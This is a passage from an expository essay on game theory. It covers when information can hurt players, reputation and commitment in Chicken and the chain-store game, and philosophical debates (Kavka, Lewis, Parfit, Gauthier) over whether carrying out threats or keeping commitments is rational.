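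Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a card game from Bassan and colleagues in which information harms both players, even though they make no agreement. The first player guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then the second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to name the colour the first did not, and each gets $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2 each.

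If only the second player has seen the card, she names its true colour every time. The first player matches her half the time by luck, so she averages $4 and he averages $1. She gains from seeing the card only if he has not seen it.

*When Curiosity Kills the Profits* (Jamison and Karlan, 2008) reports a similar effect in an experiment with first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Bidders earned more when they did not know each other's valuations than when they did. Theory predicts that if all the bidders value the prize equally and know it, they will bid away all their profit. If they do not know each other's valuations, they should bid less and keep some of it.

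A player can even earn less than a rival who knows less. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) gives an example in which two people each decide whether to invest in a project whose quality is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. If both invest, each gets a payoff equal to the quality. If only one invests, that person gets the quality minus 1 and the other gets nothing. The first investor knows the quality. The second has only a crude signal, which is always bad for the worst project, always good for the best, and equally likely to be good or bad for the middle one.

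The first investor therefore invests in the two better projects, and the second invests when her signal is good. They do equally well with the best and worst projects. With the middling one, the first always invests but the second joins him only half the time, so he averages 0.25. She averages 0.375 because he always invests when she does. He knows everything about the project but cannot tell whether she will invest in the middling one, while she knows he will invest whenever her signal is good. Awaya and Krishna point out that this compares two players with each other, so it does not show that the first investor would gain by knowing less.

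Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) show in *'I Don't Want to Know !'* that information can affect the players in almost any way. It may benefit both players, only the player who receives it, or only the player who does not, or it may harm both. The exception is a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and even this exception holds only under certain conditions.

*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2001) identifies a class of games in which information helps everyone. In these games, one result achievable with the better information is at least as good for every player as any other. The players can reach that result in equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any of them more. If no single result is best for everyone, information may still help, but the payoffs alone cannot guarantee it. For any such range of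 achievable payoffs, Bassan and colleagues can construct a game in which some player does better in an equilibrium with less information.

Chicken does not meet the theorem's condition, because no outcome is best for both drivers. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a driver could be worse off if she learns more about her opponent.

### Learning in secret

Most examples meant to show that knowledge can hurt a player compare a game in which she has some information with one in which she does not. The other players know which game they are in, so what they know about her changes too. In *The Positive Value of Information* (1991), Abraham Neyman argues that both situations should be treated as parts of one larger game, in which the other players do not know which situation has come about. If only her own information improves in this larger game, she cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

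This is because the others cannot see whether she has the information, so they behave the same either way. She is therefore in the same position as someone making a decision that depends on the weather, and Blackwell's reasoning applies.

Suppose, for example, that a share r of Rows can read types and the others go straight. Column knows r but cannot tell whether the Row he faces is a reader. As before, 20% of drivers are committed from the start and the rest can commit if they wish. If Column commits, he gets 4 against a reader and 1 against anyone else, an average of 1 + 3r. If he doesn't commit, he gets 2, so he stays free to swerve as long as r is below 1/3. Readers then average 3.6 and other Rows 3.4, so within this game the ability to read types is worth 0.2, the same as against drivers who could not adapt.

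When r is above 1/3, every Column commits. Rows who cannot read types realise this and swerve, as readers do, so every Row gets 2. Readers are still no worse off than other Rows, in line with Neyman's theorem, but all Rows are worse off than when readers were rare.

Neyman's result therefore shows that Row has nothing to lose by accepting a secret report on Column. Whether she should want to belong to a population known to receive such reports is a separate question. An individual Row might gain by acquiring the ability to read types, even though each new reader brings the population closer to the point where the ability makes everybody worse off.

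### Which equilibrium to compare

When r is below 1/3, the example also has an equilibrium in which every Column commits and every Row swerves. If Rows who cannot read types always swerve, a Column who commits gets 4 against every Row and has no reason to stop. So if r rises from 20% to 40%, Row's average payoff may fall from 3.44 to 2 or stay at 2, depending on which equilibrium is played at 20%.

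Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point out that this ambiguity affects any comparison of a game before and after somebody gains information. Each version may have several equilibria, and their number may change, so the measured value of the information depends on which two equilibria one compares. A person facing nature doesn't have this problem, because she has one best attainable payoff before the information and one after it.

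Their solution is to compare games that are almost identical. They describe a game by a list of numbers, such as the error rates of a report that one player receives. They then pick the equilibrium that the players are actually in and follow it as those numbers change very slightly. The *marginal value of information* to a player is

(change in her expected payoff) ÷ (change in the amount of information).

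In economics, the marginal value of a good is the benefit of having slightly more of it. The marginal value of information is similarly the ratio of the change in a player's payoff to the change in the amount of information, which might be measured as the average number of bits a report conveys about what it describes. If the ratio is negative, the player gains from a change that reduces the information or loses from one that increases it.

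The ratio depends on how the numbers change, since there may be many ways to make a report slightly more informative. A player's payoff and her information each have a direction of change that raises them fastest. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that, unless these two directions are the same, her information has negative marginal value for some small change. With two or more numbers to vary, the directions coincide only by a special accident. In this sense, every game can *generically* have negative marginal value of information.

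Bertschinger and colleagues' theorem is consistent with Blackwell's, even though it covers decisions with only one player. Blackwell's theorem concerns garbling, whereas theirs allows the numbers to change in any way. Suppose x = −10, Column is equally likely to be committed or to swerve, and there are two possible reports on Column's type. The first is wrong 10% of the time about either type. The second never misses a committed driver but wrongly describes 30% of drivers who would swerve as committed.

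| Report | Information about Column's type | Row's best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 2.5 |
| Wrong 10% of the time about either type | 0.53 bits | 2.5 |
| Never misses a committed driver, 30% false alarms | 0.49 bits | 2.85 |

The second report conveys less information but is more useful to Row, because she loses 12 if she misses a committed driver and only 1 on a false alarm. The first is useless to her because, like a 90% accurate forecast of his move, it never makes her sure enough to go straight. Neither report is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's theorem does not rank them.

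This makes the general theorem less alarming than it sounds. Much of the negative value comes from measuring information with a single number that ignores how much each mistake reduces the payoff, and this part would arise even if Column were a machine. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that economists rejected such measures for this reason, but reply that a single number is useful for studying one particular game with known payoffs.

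Their results about several players are closer to Row's situation, in which Column's adapting harms Row. They show that slightly reducing the information in a game can often benefit every player, though not if one player's gain is always another's loss. They tested this on Bagwell's game, in which a follower sees a leader's move imperfectly, and assumed that players usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. In the equilibrium that favours the leader most, both players could always gain from some change that reduced how much the follower's signal could convey. In a neighbouring equilibrium, no such change existed.

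These results concern only small changes in information. Even where both players would gain from having slightly less, they would not necessarily be better off with none.

Bertschinger and colleagues also give an example in which full information makes thousands of people worse off, based on Braess's paradox, a puzzle about traffic. 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers divide equally, and each journey takes 65 minutes. A new four-minute link then connects the two narrow roads, so drivers can avoid the wide ones. Each driver gains by taking the link, whatever the others do, so they all take it and the journey lasts 84 minutes.

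Now suppose the link is open only one day in ten. If the drivers cannot find out whether it is open, none of them risks the detour, and the journey always takes 65 minutes. If they all know every morning, they all use it when it is open, and the average journey time rises to 66.9 minutes. If only one driver knew the link was open, that driver would save about 20 minutes by taking it.

### Paying to learn an opponent's preferences

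Gauer and Kuzmics (2017), in *Cognitive Empathy in Conflict Situations*, show that in one important class of games players will acquire secret information only some of the time, even if having it cannot hurt them and no matter how little acquiring it lowers their payoff.

They study games like matching pennies, such as a penalty kick in football. Each player knows whether the other wants the two choices to match or to differ, but not how strongly the other cares about each outcome. A goalkeeper with a bruised left side, for instance, may slightly prefer to dive to the right. Before learning their own preferences, each player can secretly pay a small cost c to learn the other's. Psychologists call understanding another person's point of view "cognitive empathy". If both players' preferences were known, each such game would have just one equilibrium, in which both choose at random.

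The two players cannot both be certain to pay to learn the other's preferences. If they were, they would play the equilibrium of the game with known preferences, in which each player is indifferent between the two options. A player who is indifferent whatever she learns gains nothing from the information, so she would do better to pick either option without paying.

The players also cannot both be certain not to pay to learn the other's type. Suppose Blue wants to match the other player's choice and Red wants to differ. If Blue never learned Red's type, he would have to treat all her types the same way. But types with different preferences are indifferent between their options at different odds of Blue's choices, so at least one type would strictly prefer one option and always choose it. Blue would then gain by learning when he was facing that type.

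Gauer and Kuzmics prove that if each player has at least two distinct types and learning the opponent's type has a small positive cost, each player's probability of learning it stays between a lower limit above 0 and an upper limit below 1. These limits do not approach 0 or 1 as the cost approaches zero.

Gauer and Kuzmics (2016), in an earlier version of the paper, calculate the exact probability of learning the opponent's type for games with two options and two types of each player. In their numerical example, one type of Red is indifferent if Blue chooses heads 50% of the time, and the other if he does so 80% of the time. Blue has to keep both types close to indifference, or he would have a strong reason to learn more. He can treat them differently only when he knows which one he faces, so to create the gap of 30 percentage points between 50% and 80%, he must learn Red's type at least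 30% of the time.

In the equilibrium, Blue learns Red's type exactly 30% of the time. When he does, he always chooses heads against the second type and never against the first. When he doesn't, he chooses heads about 71% of the time. Overall, he chooses heads roughly 80% of the time against the second type and 50% against the first. The corresponding averages for Blue's two types are 50% and 67%, so Red learns his type about 17% of the time. A player learns the opponent's type more often when the opponent's types differ more.

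The players make no overall profit from this. As long as the cost of learning is small, each player's average payoff after subtracting it is the same as if both had always known everything at no cost. If the cost were so high that neither player learned, Red would average −0.25 instead of −0.7 in this example, and Blue 0.75 instead of 0.83. In some other games of this kind, both players would be better off if neither could learn.

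Chicken is outside the theorem because it has equilibria in which both players make definite choices. Gauer and Kuzmics discuss such games separately, and in them the value of information depends on what it reveals. If everyone knows that Row will go straight and Column will swerve, Row gains nothing by learning how much Column fears a crash. But if Column may always go straight whatever Row does, she will pay to find out whether he will, as long as it costs less than the smaller of m and 1 − m when x = 1. She may also pay to learn how much a crash would hurt him in equilibria where drivers with different fears behave differently.

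### Predicting an opponent and changing him

*On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* traces the difference between games and ordinary decisions to the fact that competitors, unlike nature, may change because somebody has investigated something. In Chicken, the two effects of being known to read types can be calculated separately. Suppose again that x = 1 and 20% of drivers are committed, and that a share a of the others will commit themselves if they learn that Row can read types. Reading types then changes her average payoff by

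0.2 − 1.6a.

She gains 0.2 by predicting drivers who do not react to her, and Blackwell's theorem guarantees that this gain is never negative. She loses 1.6a because some drivers who would have swerved for her now go straight. Being known to read types therefore harms her on balance if a, the share who react this way, is more than one in eight.

The second effect can also be in her favour. Suppose instead that 60% of drivers are committed and the rest are maximisers who cannot commit themselves. If Row cannot tell them apart, she swerves for everyone. The maximisers know this and go straight, so she gets 2. A secret report on Column's type would be worthless to her, because both types go straight anyway. But if the maximisers know that she can read types, and expect her to hold her course against anyone who is not committed, they will swerve, which raises her average to 2.8.

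A third party may also profit from deciding who knows what. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) analyse a "maven", an outsider who has information that matters to the players but does not play the game. They ask which outcomes the maven can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players, and use the answer to value the information.

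Suppose that 20% of drivers are committed, that nobody can change type, and that a third party can prove Column's type to Row. Row would pay up to 0.2 for this information, since it would save her from a crash one time in five. A committed Column would pay up to 3 for her to have it, because without it she would go straight and he would get 1 instead of 4. Before Column knows his own type, Row's having the information is worth 0.6 to him on average, so the third party could charge him three times as much as it could charge Row.

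## How doubt about a player's type gives it the power to threaten

When nobody can prove a driver's type, an ordinary driver may pass for a committed one. This is hard to do in a single round, because any driver can claim to be committed. But if she plays many rounds and later opponents can see how she behaved in earlier ones, she can keep acting like a committed driver until they expect her to go straight. A player who can't bind herself may therefore gain almost as much as one who can.

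### The chain-store game

The usual starting point is *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), in which a chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential rival in each. The rivals decide one after another whether to open a shop, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival enters, the store can either share the market or start a price war. The payoffs below are one case of those in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982).

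| What happens in a town | Store's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 2 | 0 |
| The rival enters and the store shares | 0 | 0.5 |
| The rival enters and the store fights | −1 | −0.5 |

In a single town, the store is like a threatener who can't bind herself, because once the rival has entered, the store does better by sharing the market.

Backward induction shows that the store can't frighten off later rivals by fighting early ones, even with 20 towns. In the last town, the store has no later rivals to frighten off, so it shares, and the rival enters. In the town before, a fight can't affect what happens in the last one, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so every rival enters, the store never fights, and it gets 0 in total.

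Selten did not think well-informed people would behave like this, and he suggested that explaining their behaviour would take a theory of limited rationality. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what rival 101 should do if there are 1,000 rivals and the store has fought the first 100. Backward induction has been wrong 100 times in a row, yet it still implies that rival 101 should enter and expect no fight.

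*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) traces the problem to the assumption that the store's preference for sharing is common knowledge. Because the rivals are certain of that preference from the start, no number of price wars can make them doubt it.

### Adding a small doubt

Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Robert Rosenthal with first arguing that real rivals could not be so sure of the store's payoffs. In their model, the rivals think there is a small probability p that the store enjoys fighting and will therefore always fight, which in effect makes it a committed type. An ordinary store has the payoffs in the table.

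A rival that enters breaks even if the chance of a fight is 1/2. In the last town, only a committed store would fight, so the rival stays out if p, the probability that the store is committed, is above 1/2.

In the second-last town, even an ordinary store may have a reason to fight, because fighting might scare off the last rival. But if p is small, it can't fight every time. If it did, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the store would have fought for nothing. In equilibrium, the ordinary store fights just often enough that, after a fight, the last rival thinks the store is committed with probability exactly 1/2. The last rival is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out half the time. This gives the store an expected gain of 1, which equals what it loses by fighting.

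By Bayes' rule, a fight raises the belief from p to 1/2 only if its overall probability was 2p. The second-last rival therefore stays out if 2p is above 1/2, or equivalently if p is above 1/4. By the same argument, each additional town halves the doubt needed to keep a rival out.

| Towns left, including this one | Rival stays out if the chance of a committed store is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
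| 2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 |
| 20 | about one in a million |

If the rivals in all 20 towns start with a doubt of one in 1,000, the first 11 stay out. An ordinary store gets 2 in each of those towns and expects nothing from the rest, so its expected total is 22 instead of 0. It doesn't have to fight any of those 11 rivals, because they foresee what would happen if they entered.

The game has other equilibria, including some in which rivals treat a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson prove that if each player's strategy is rational at every point and a fight never makes rivals think the store is less likely to be committed, every equilibrium leads to the same play, except at special values of p.

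Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result without assuming that any store enjoys fighting. In their model, rivals merely suspect that the store is following a simple rule, such as always fighting. As this suspicion shrinks towards zero, so does the probability of an actual price war, but the probability that the threat of one deters entry does not. They mention the "fighting ships" that shipping companies once used to undercut new competitors, but admit it is hard to know whether the companies were trying to deter others.

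### The same effect in Chicken

Suppose Row plays Chicken repeatedly with x = 1, each time against a new Column who has seen all the earlier rounds. If everyone knew she was an ordinary maximiser, then in one equilibrium every Column would go straight and she would always swerve, for a payoff of 2 in each round. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) prove in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that even a slight doubt about her type eliminates such equilibria if she is patient enough.

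Suppose the first Column thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that Row is committed, and suppose she goes straight every time. A Column risks going straight himself only if he thinks the chance that she will go straight is at most 1/2. When she does go straight, later Columns update their belief that she is committed:

new belief = old belief ÷ probability that she would go straight.

Since the probability was at most 1/2, the belief at least doubles each time a Column makes this mistake. Starting from 1%, six doublings bring it to 64%. A seventh would take it above 100%, so Row can crash at most six times. In every other round Column swerves and she gets 4.

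Over 100 rounds, she therefore averages at least 3.82. She may do this without ever convincing anyone that she is committed, since the Columns only need to expect her to go straight. She might not go straight every time in equilibrium, but she must do at least as well as if she did.

The maximum number of crashes rises slowly as the initial doubt about Row's type shrinks. Even if the first Column thought the chance that Row was committed was only one in a million, Row could crash at most 19 times. The maximum is lower when crashes are more destructive. When x = −10, a Column goes straight only if he thinks the chance that Row will go straight is at most 1/13, so each crash multiplies the belief that Row is committed by at least 13. If that belief starts at 1 in 100, a single crash is enough to make all later Columns swerve.

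Row has to be patient because the crashes may all come at the start. Suppose that the game has no fixed end and that she values each round at d times the one before, where d is less than 1. Going straight every time then guarantees her a weighted average of at least

(1 − d⁶) × 1 + d⁶ × 4 = 1 + 3d⁶,

which is a case of the general bound in Manea (2016), in *Reputation*. If d is 0.99, she is sure of 3.82, but if d is 0.9, she is sure of only 2.59. When d is below about 0.83, the guarantee is worth less than the 2 she could get by always swerving. An impatient chain store has the same problem. With the payoffs above, Kreps and Wilson's results imply that an ordinary store will give in to the first rival who enters if it values each town at less than a third of the one before.

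Levine and Fudenberg's bound holds as long as the Columns give some probability to the committed type, whatever other types they consider possible. It is therefore more robust than the chain-store result, which depends on what type the rivals have in mind. For instance, a small chance that the store always shares the market would not deter anybody.

### When later opponents see the past imperfectly

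Row's reputation depends on later Columns knowing what she did. Wolitzky explains that a version of the bound still holds if later Columns receive only unreliable reports, as long as they understand how unreliable the reports are. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, shows that even a tiny misunderstanding of that unreliability can remove the benefit of reputation.

Vong's example is a firm that wants a reputation for hard work. Suppose it gets a good review 90% of the time if it works hard and 50% of the time if it doesn't. If customers know this and think the firm might be committed to working hard, a patient firm can get an average payoff close to 2. If they know it isn't committed, it can get at most 1.75. Now suppose they wrongly think a committed firm would get good reviews 91% of the time. Even a firm that always works hard gets them only 90% of the time, so over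 a long period its reviews fit an ordinary firm better than the customers' idea of a committed one. As a result, a patient firm again gets at most 1.75.

This kind of mistake is harmless if the firm can still match what customers expect. For instance, if customers think a committed firm works hard only part of the time and slightly overestimate the reviews such a firm gets, the firm can build a reputation by working hard a little more often.

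Noisy reviews can also gradually destroy a reputation. Once customers trust the firm, one bad review hardly matters to them, so the firm is tempted to slack now and then. Wolitzky describes a theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showing that these lapses eventually reveal that the firm is ordinary. The theorem doesn't apply to a reputation for going straight in Chicken, because going straight is already Row's best reply when Column swerves.

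### When both players are there to stay

So far a different Column has played each round and cared only about that round. If the same Column plays every round, he may crash today in the hope that Row will yield tomorrow. He also has to consider how she will treat him after he yields. He has seen only how she behaves while he resists, and she might become even more hostile once he stops. In many games this fear can keep a long-lived opponent from ever yielding, however consistently the other player has behaved.

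Chicken is an exception if Row is much more patient than Column. Column can always get at least 2 by swerving, and he gets exactly 2 if he swerves while Row goes straight, so she can't treat him worse after he yields. A result that Wolitzky credits to Schmidt therefore guarantees Row a payoff close to 4.

There is no such guarantee if the players are equally patient. The more Row cares about the future, the longer she will hold out, but so will Column, who then needs stronger evidence before he gives up. Wolitzky even describes a game in which the players want the same thing. Each gets 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each might be committed to B. If they are patient and the chance of commitment is small, there is still an equilibrium in which both get almost nothing.

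Both players are worse off when each has a reputation to defend. Kreps and Wilson consider a store that faces the same rival repeatedly, where each is unsure whether the other will ever give in. They call the resulting price war a game of "chicken". In each round, an ordinary player who is still fighting has a small chance of giving in.

A rough calculation for Chicken shows why the fighting can last so long. Suppose that x = 1, that 100 rounds remain, and that whoever yields first must yield in all of them. The winner gets 4 a round instead of 2, a total gain of 200, while one more crash gives a driver only 1 less than yielding. Holding out for another round is therefore worthwhile if the other driver has even about a 1 in 200 chance of yielding, although two drivers who are both really committed will never yield.

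### When opponents learn the true type

If the 20 rivals could publicly verify the store's type before the first town, an ordinary store would lose its reputation. Every rival would enter and get 0.5, and the store would get 0 instead of 22. In the earlier example, Row's known ability to read types harmed her because the Columns responded by committing themselves. Here the rivals would gain from knowing the store's type because an ordinary store cannot commit itself.

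The rivals gain only because the information is public. If one of the first ten privately discovered that the store was ordinary, it would still do better to stay out, because the store would certainly fight it to keep its reputation with the others. Kreps and Wilson report Paul Milgrom's remark that this reputation can survive even if every rival knows that the store is ordinary, as long as they are unsure whether the others know. Each rival then expects the store to fight in order to deter any who might still be in doubt.

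If it is common knowledge that Row is ordinary, she is no longer guaranteed a payoff of nearly 4 in repeated Chicken, but she won't necessarily lose. There is still an equilibrium in which every Column swerves, as well as one in which Row always swerves.

Barrachina Monfort (2012), in *Theoretical Models of Industrial Espionage*, considers a rival that spies on a firm's costs before deciding whether to enter the market. The firm may charge a low price to look like an efficient producer that would be hard to compete with. If both sides know that the spying is very accurate, an inefficient firm cannot pass for an efficient one, because the rival would probably find out. If the spying is moderately accurate, the firm may still pretend to be efficient, but the rival enters whenever its spies report high costs.

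### Spying on the store's plans

A rival might instead try to learn how the store has decided to respond. Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, study games in which both players choose their strategies in advance and one can buy unreliable information about the other's. In chain-store games, they find that spying is part of an equilibrium exactly when the store's payoff under backward induction differs from what it could get by committing first. The price affects whether the rival buys information, but not which information it buys. A rival that buys a report acts as if it were certainly true. The earlier working paper (Solan and Yariv, 1998) found that when spying is cheap enough, some stores fight and others share the market.

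A simplified example with one town shows how this can happen. Suppose the store secretly fixes its policy, and the rival can pay 0.05 for a completely reliable report of it. In one equilibrium, 10% of stores plan to fight and a third of rivals buy the report. A store that plans to fight gets 2 when the rival has bought a report and −1 when it hasn't, for an average of 0. A store that plans to share also gets 0, because every rival then enters. The rival averages 0.4 whether it buys the report or enters without one.

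Some stores plan to fight only because some rivals will find out in time, and rivals pay for reports only because some stores plan to fight. In this example, spying doesn't help either side. If every store shared, the rivals would get 0.5 and nobody would have a reason to spy, so that outcome is still an equilibrium.

In another of Barrachina Monfort's models, the incumbent firm benefits from being spied on. It can expand its capacity, which would make entry unprofitable, but the rival can't see directly whether it has done so. If both firms know that the rival's spying is accurate enough, the rival expects to gain nothing from it, while the incumbent gains so much that it would be willing to help pay for better spying. Accurate spying on a firm's actions can help the firm by showing the rival that it has committed itself, whereas accurate spying on its type exposes a bluff.

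### Appearing irrational

Rivals may fear that a player will fight even when they see no sensible reason for it to. Kreps and Wilson quote the economist F. M. Scherer, who thought that fear of irrational aggression might explain why competitors don't enter a market on a large scale. Ellsberg also listed appearing irrational as a way to make a threat plausible. Judging by the reputation models, pretending to be irrational might work only if the opponent already thinks the player could really be irrational, and the player does something that a sane player probably wouldn't.

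Some evidence from international politics suggests that a reputation for recklessness can bring concessions. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia rather than find out whether he would go to war over it. But Hitler had been preparing to invade, so this is better evidence for the value of being reckless than for the value of pretending. His recklessness stopped winning concessions after he broke his word and occupied Prague in March 1939. Britain promised to defend Poland and declared war when he invaded it in September. His threats had become more believable, but nobody could trust that concessions would satisfy him.

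Richard Nixon's attempt to seem irrational is a clearer case of pretence, and it failed. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, and called this his "Madman Theory". In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert. He expected the Soviet Union to notice and hoped it would press North Vietnam to settle. The Soviet Union made no concessions over Vietnam, and the war continued. The alert ended within weeks without any attack, so a sane president might have ordered it as a bluff.

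## Whether agents that make or resist threats still maximise expected utility

When an ordinary store fights a price war to frighten later rivals, it is maximising its expected payoff, because the later rivals stay out. A threat is harder to explain when there are no later rounds. In the worked threat game, A gets 2 if B pays, −1 if she punishes a refusal and 0 if she relents. Suppose nine in ten targets would pay someone who really would punish a refusal. Being that sort of person is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 to A for each target, while being someone who relents is worth nothing. A therefore maximises her expected utility by being someone who would carry out the threat, even though whenever a target refuses, she gets −1 by punishing him and would get 0 by relenting.

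A binding forfeit would remove the difficulty, because it would make punishing A's better option when the time came. The puzzle concerns an agent who has no such device and whose options all remain open. The philosopher David Gauthier called an agent a *straightforward maximiser* if she always takes the act with the highest expected utility from then on, whatever she intended earlier. A straightforward maximiser would relent, and B would expect her to. So either an agent who punishes is irrational, or straightforward maximisation is the wrong account of rationality.

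### Kavka's two puzzles

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka made the problem precise by imagining a nuclear power that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, since spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the defender would have conclusive moral reasons against it. Kavka also assumes that the intention would very likely prevent the attack and that the threatened harm is at most roughly equal to the harm of the attack. He calls this a *special deterrent situation* and admits that real examples may be rare because bluffing usually has some chance of success.

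Intending to retaliate can maximise expected utility even when retaliating would not. Suppose an attack is worth −100 and retaliation a further −50, and a sincere intention to retaliate cuts the risk of attack from 50% to 5%. Forming the intention has an expected value of 0.05 × −150 = −7.5, compared with 0.5 × −100 = −50 for not forming it. But once an attack has happened, retaliating lowers the total from −100 to −150.

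Kavka drew three paradoxes from such cases. First, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention can do good by deterring someone else, and if it does, the act never takes place. Second, a rational and morally good defender cannot form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. Third, she may therefore have a duty to corrupt herself, perhaps through a re-education programme that makes her care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Her future self would then be willing to carry out the threat, like the thug hired by Schelling's extortionist.

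Kavka's later toxin puzzle leaves out the enemy and the moral question. In the original 1983 wording, which Somers (2010) quotes in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. You need not drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

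Once you have the money, drinking the toxin can only make you ill. If you know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink it, it is hard to see how you can intend to. A nuclear defender may hope never to have to carry out the retaliation she intends, but anyone who wins the million will have to decide whether to drink.

### Useful irrationality

It may be rational to form the intention to retaliate but irrational to act on it. The philosopher David Lewis took this view in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He saw no contradiction in it, because forming the intention and later retaliating are different acts. Unfortunately, forming the intention, which a person ought to do, may cause her to retaliate, which she ought not to do.

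Lewis applied the same reasoning to the people who would launch the missiles. If their intention to retaliate is the best protection their country has, they were right to form it, but they are now ready to commit a massacre for no purpose. Lewis called such a person a strange mixture of good and evil and saw no need for a single verdict. He also thought that actual American nuclear policy was not a case of this paradox.

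The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a similar view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). In a case he credits to Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can no longer influence him with threats. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit stipulates that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so these acts don't help to convince the robber that threats won't work. It was rational to take the drug, but that doesn't make it rational to burn the manuscripts.

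On this view, A may well have reason to turn herself into someone who punishes. Doing so is even rational under straightforward maximisation if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, because acquiring the disposition is itself an act with good consequences. But she cannot then call the punishment itself rational.

However, A may be unable to acquire the disposition just by deciding to. If she believes that punishing B would be irrational, she may need a drug, a hypnotist or some other costly method. Gauthier objected that rationality then becomes an obstacle that the agent must get around. Parfit replied that bad reasoning would still be bad even if somebody rewarded it. He granted that A might benefit from believing that punishing B was rational, but the benefit would not make the belief true. A demon could, for example, reward people for the belief that an act is rational only if the agent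 is named Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie.

### Gauthier's first answer

Gauthier had argued in 1984, in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the central argument roughly as follows:

1. Intending to retaliate maximises expected utility, so it is rational.
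2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
3. Therefore retaliating is rational.

The argument is valid, but an opponent can deny its conclusion and infer that one of its premises is false. If retaliating is irrational because it only adds to the harm, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, then intending to retaliate is irrational, however useful the intention would be. Lewis instead rejected the second premise.

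Gauthier started with the intention because he thought a rational agent should choose the dispositions that serve her best, then act on them. He used the same idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to argue that morality can be rational. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, a person does best by acquiring a disposition to act morally towards others who have the same disposition. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a *constrained maximiser*. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where people can tell each other's dispositions, she cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. Straightforward maximisers miss out on this cooperation because nobody trusts them.

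Gauthier accused Lewis of inconsistency for accepting a deterrent policy while rejecting the acts it required. But Parfit points out that the policy doesn't need the acts to succeed. B pays because A is disposed to punish him, and if B refuses, punishing him doesn't help the policy succeed. A can therefore accept the policy and still regard the punishment as an irrational side effect. Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's reasoning about deterrence made sense only if a prior commitment ensured that the defender would carry out the threat, which removes the choice that the puzzle is about.

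Parfit also tested the theory on someone who resists threats. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide what he is like. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb unless the other obeys him. To preserve his freedom, the second man becomes someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first demands a coconut and threatens to kill them both if he doesn't get it. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the second man to keep the coconut and die, because he had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion.

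### Assurances without threats

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up his defence of deterrence but still held that it can be rational to act to one's disadvantage because of an earlier commitment. His main example, adapted from David Hume, is a farmer who needs help with her harvest next week. Her neighbour will help if he expects her to help him a week later. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she will have nothing to gain by keeping her word, and he can tell whether she is sincere.

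With payoffs borrowed from a related example of Gauthier's, the farmer gets 5 if she harvests alone, 8 if they help each other, and 10 if she accepts his help and gives none in return. A straightforward maximiser would break her word after he had helped her, to get 10. He can foresee that, so he doesn't help her and she gets 5. Gauthier thinks she should compare the 8 she gets by keeping her word with the 5 she would have had if she had never given it. Because she is still better off for having made the commitment, he concludes that it is rational to honour it.

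| | Never makes the commitment | Makes it and carries it out | Makes it and breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Farmer, after receiving help** | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| **Toxin, after receiving the money** | nothing | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million |
| **A, after B has refused** | 0 | −1 | 0 |

By this test, you should drink the toxin. Gauthier points out that you would willingly spend an uncomfortable night strapped to a couch, with a tube ready to pour the toxin into your mouth, if the billionaire accepted that as proof of your intention. Making up your mind to drink would earn the same money without the uncomfortable night. Lewis could agree that this would be better, if you could do it, and still deny that you would have any reason to drink.

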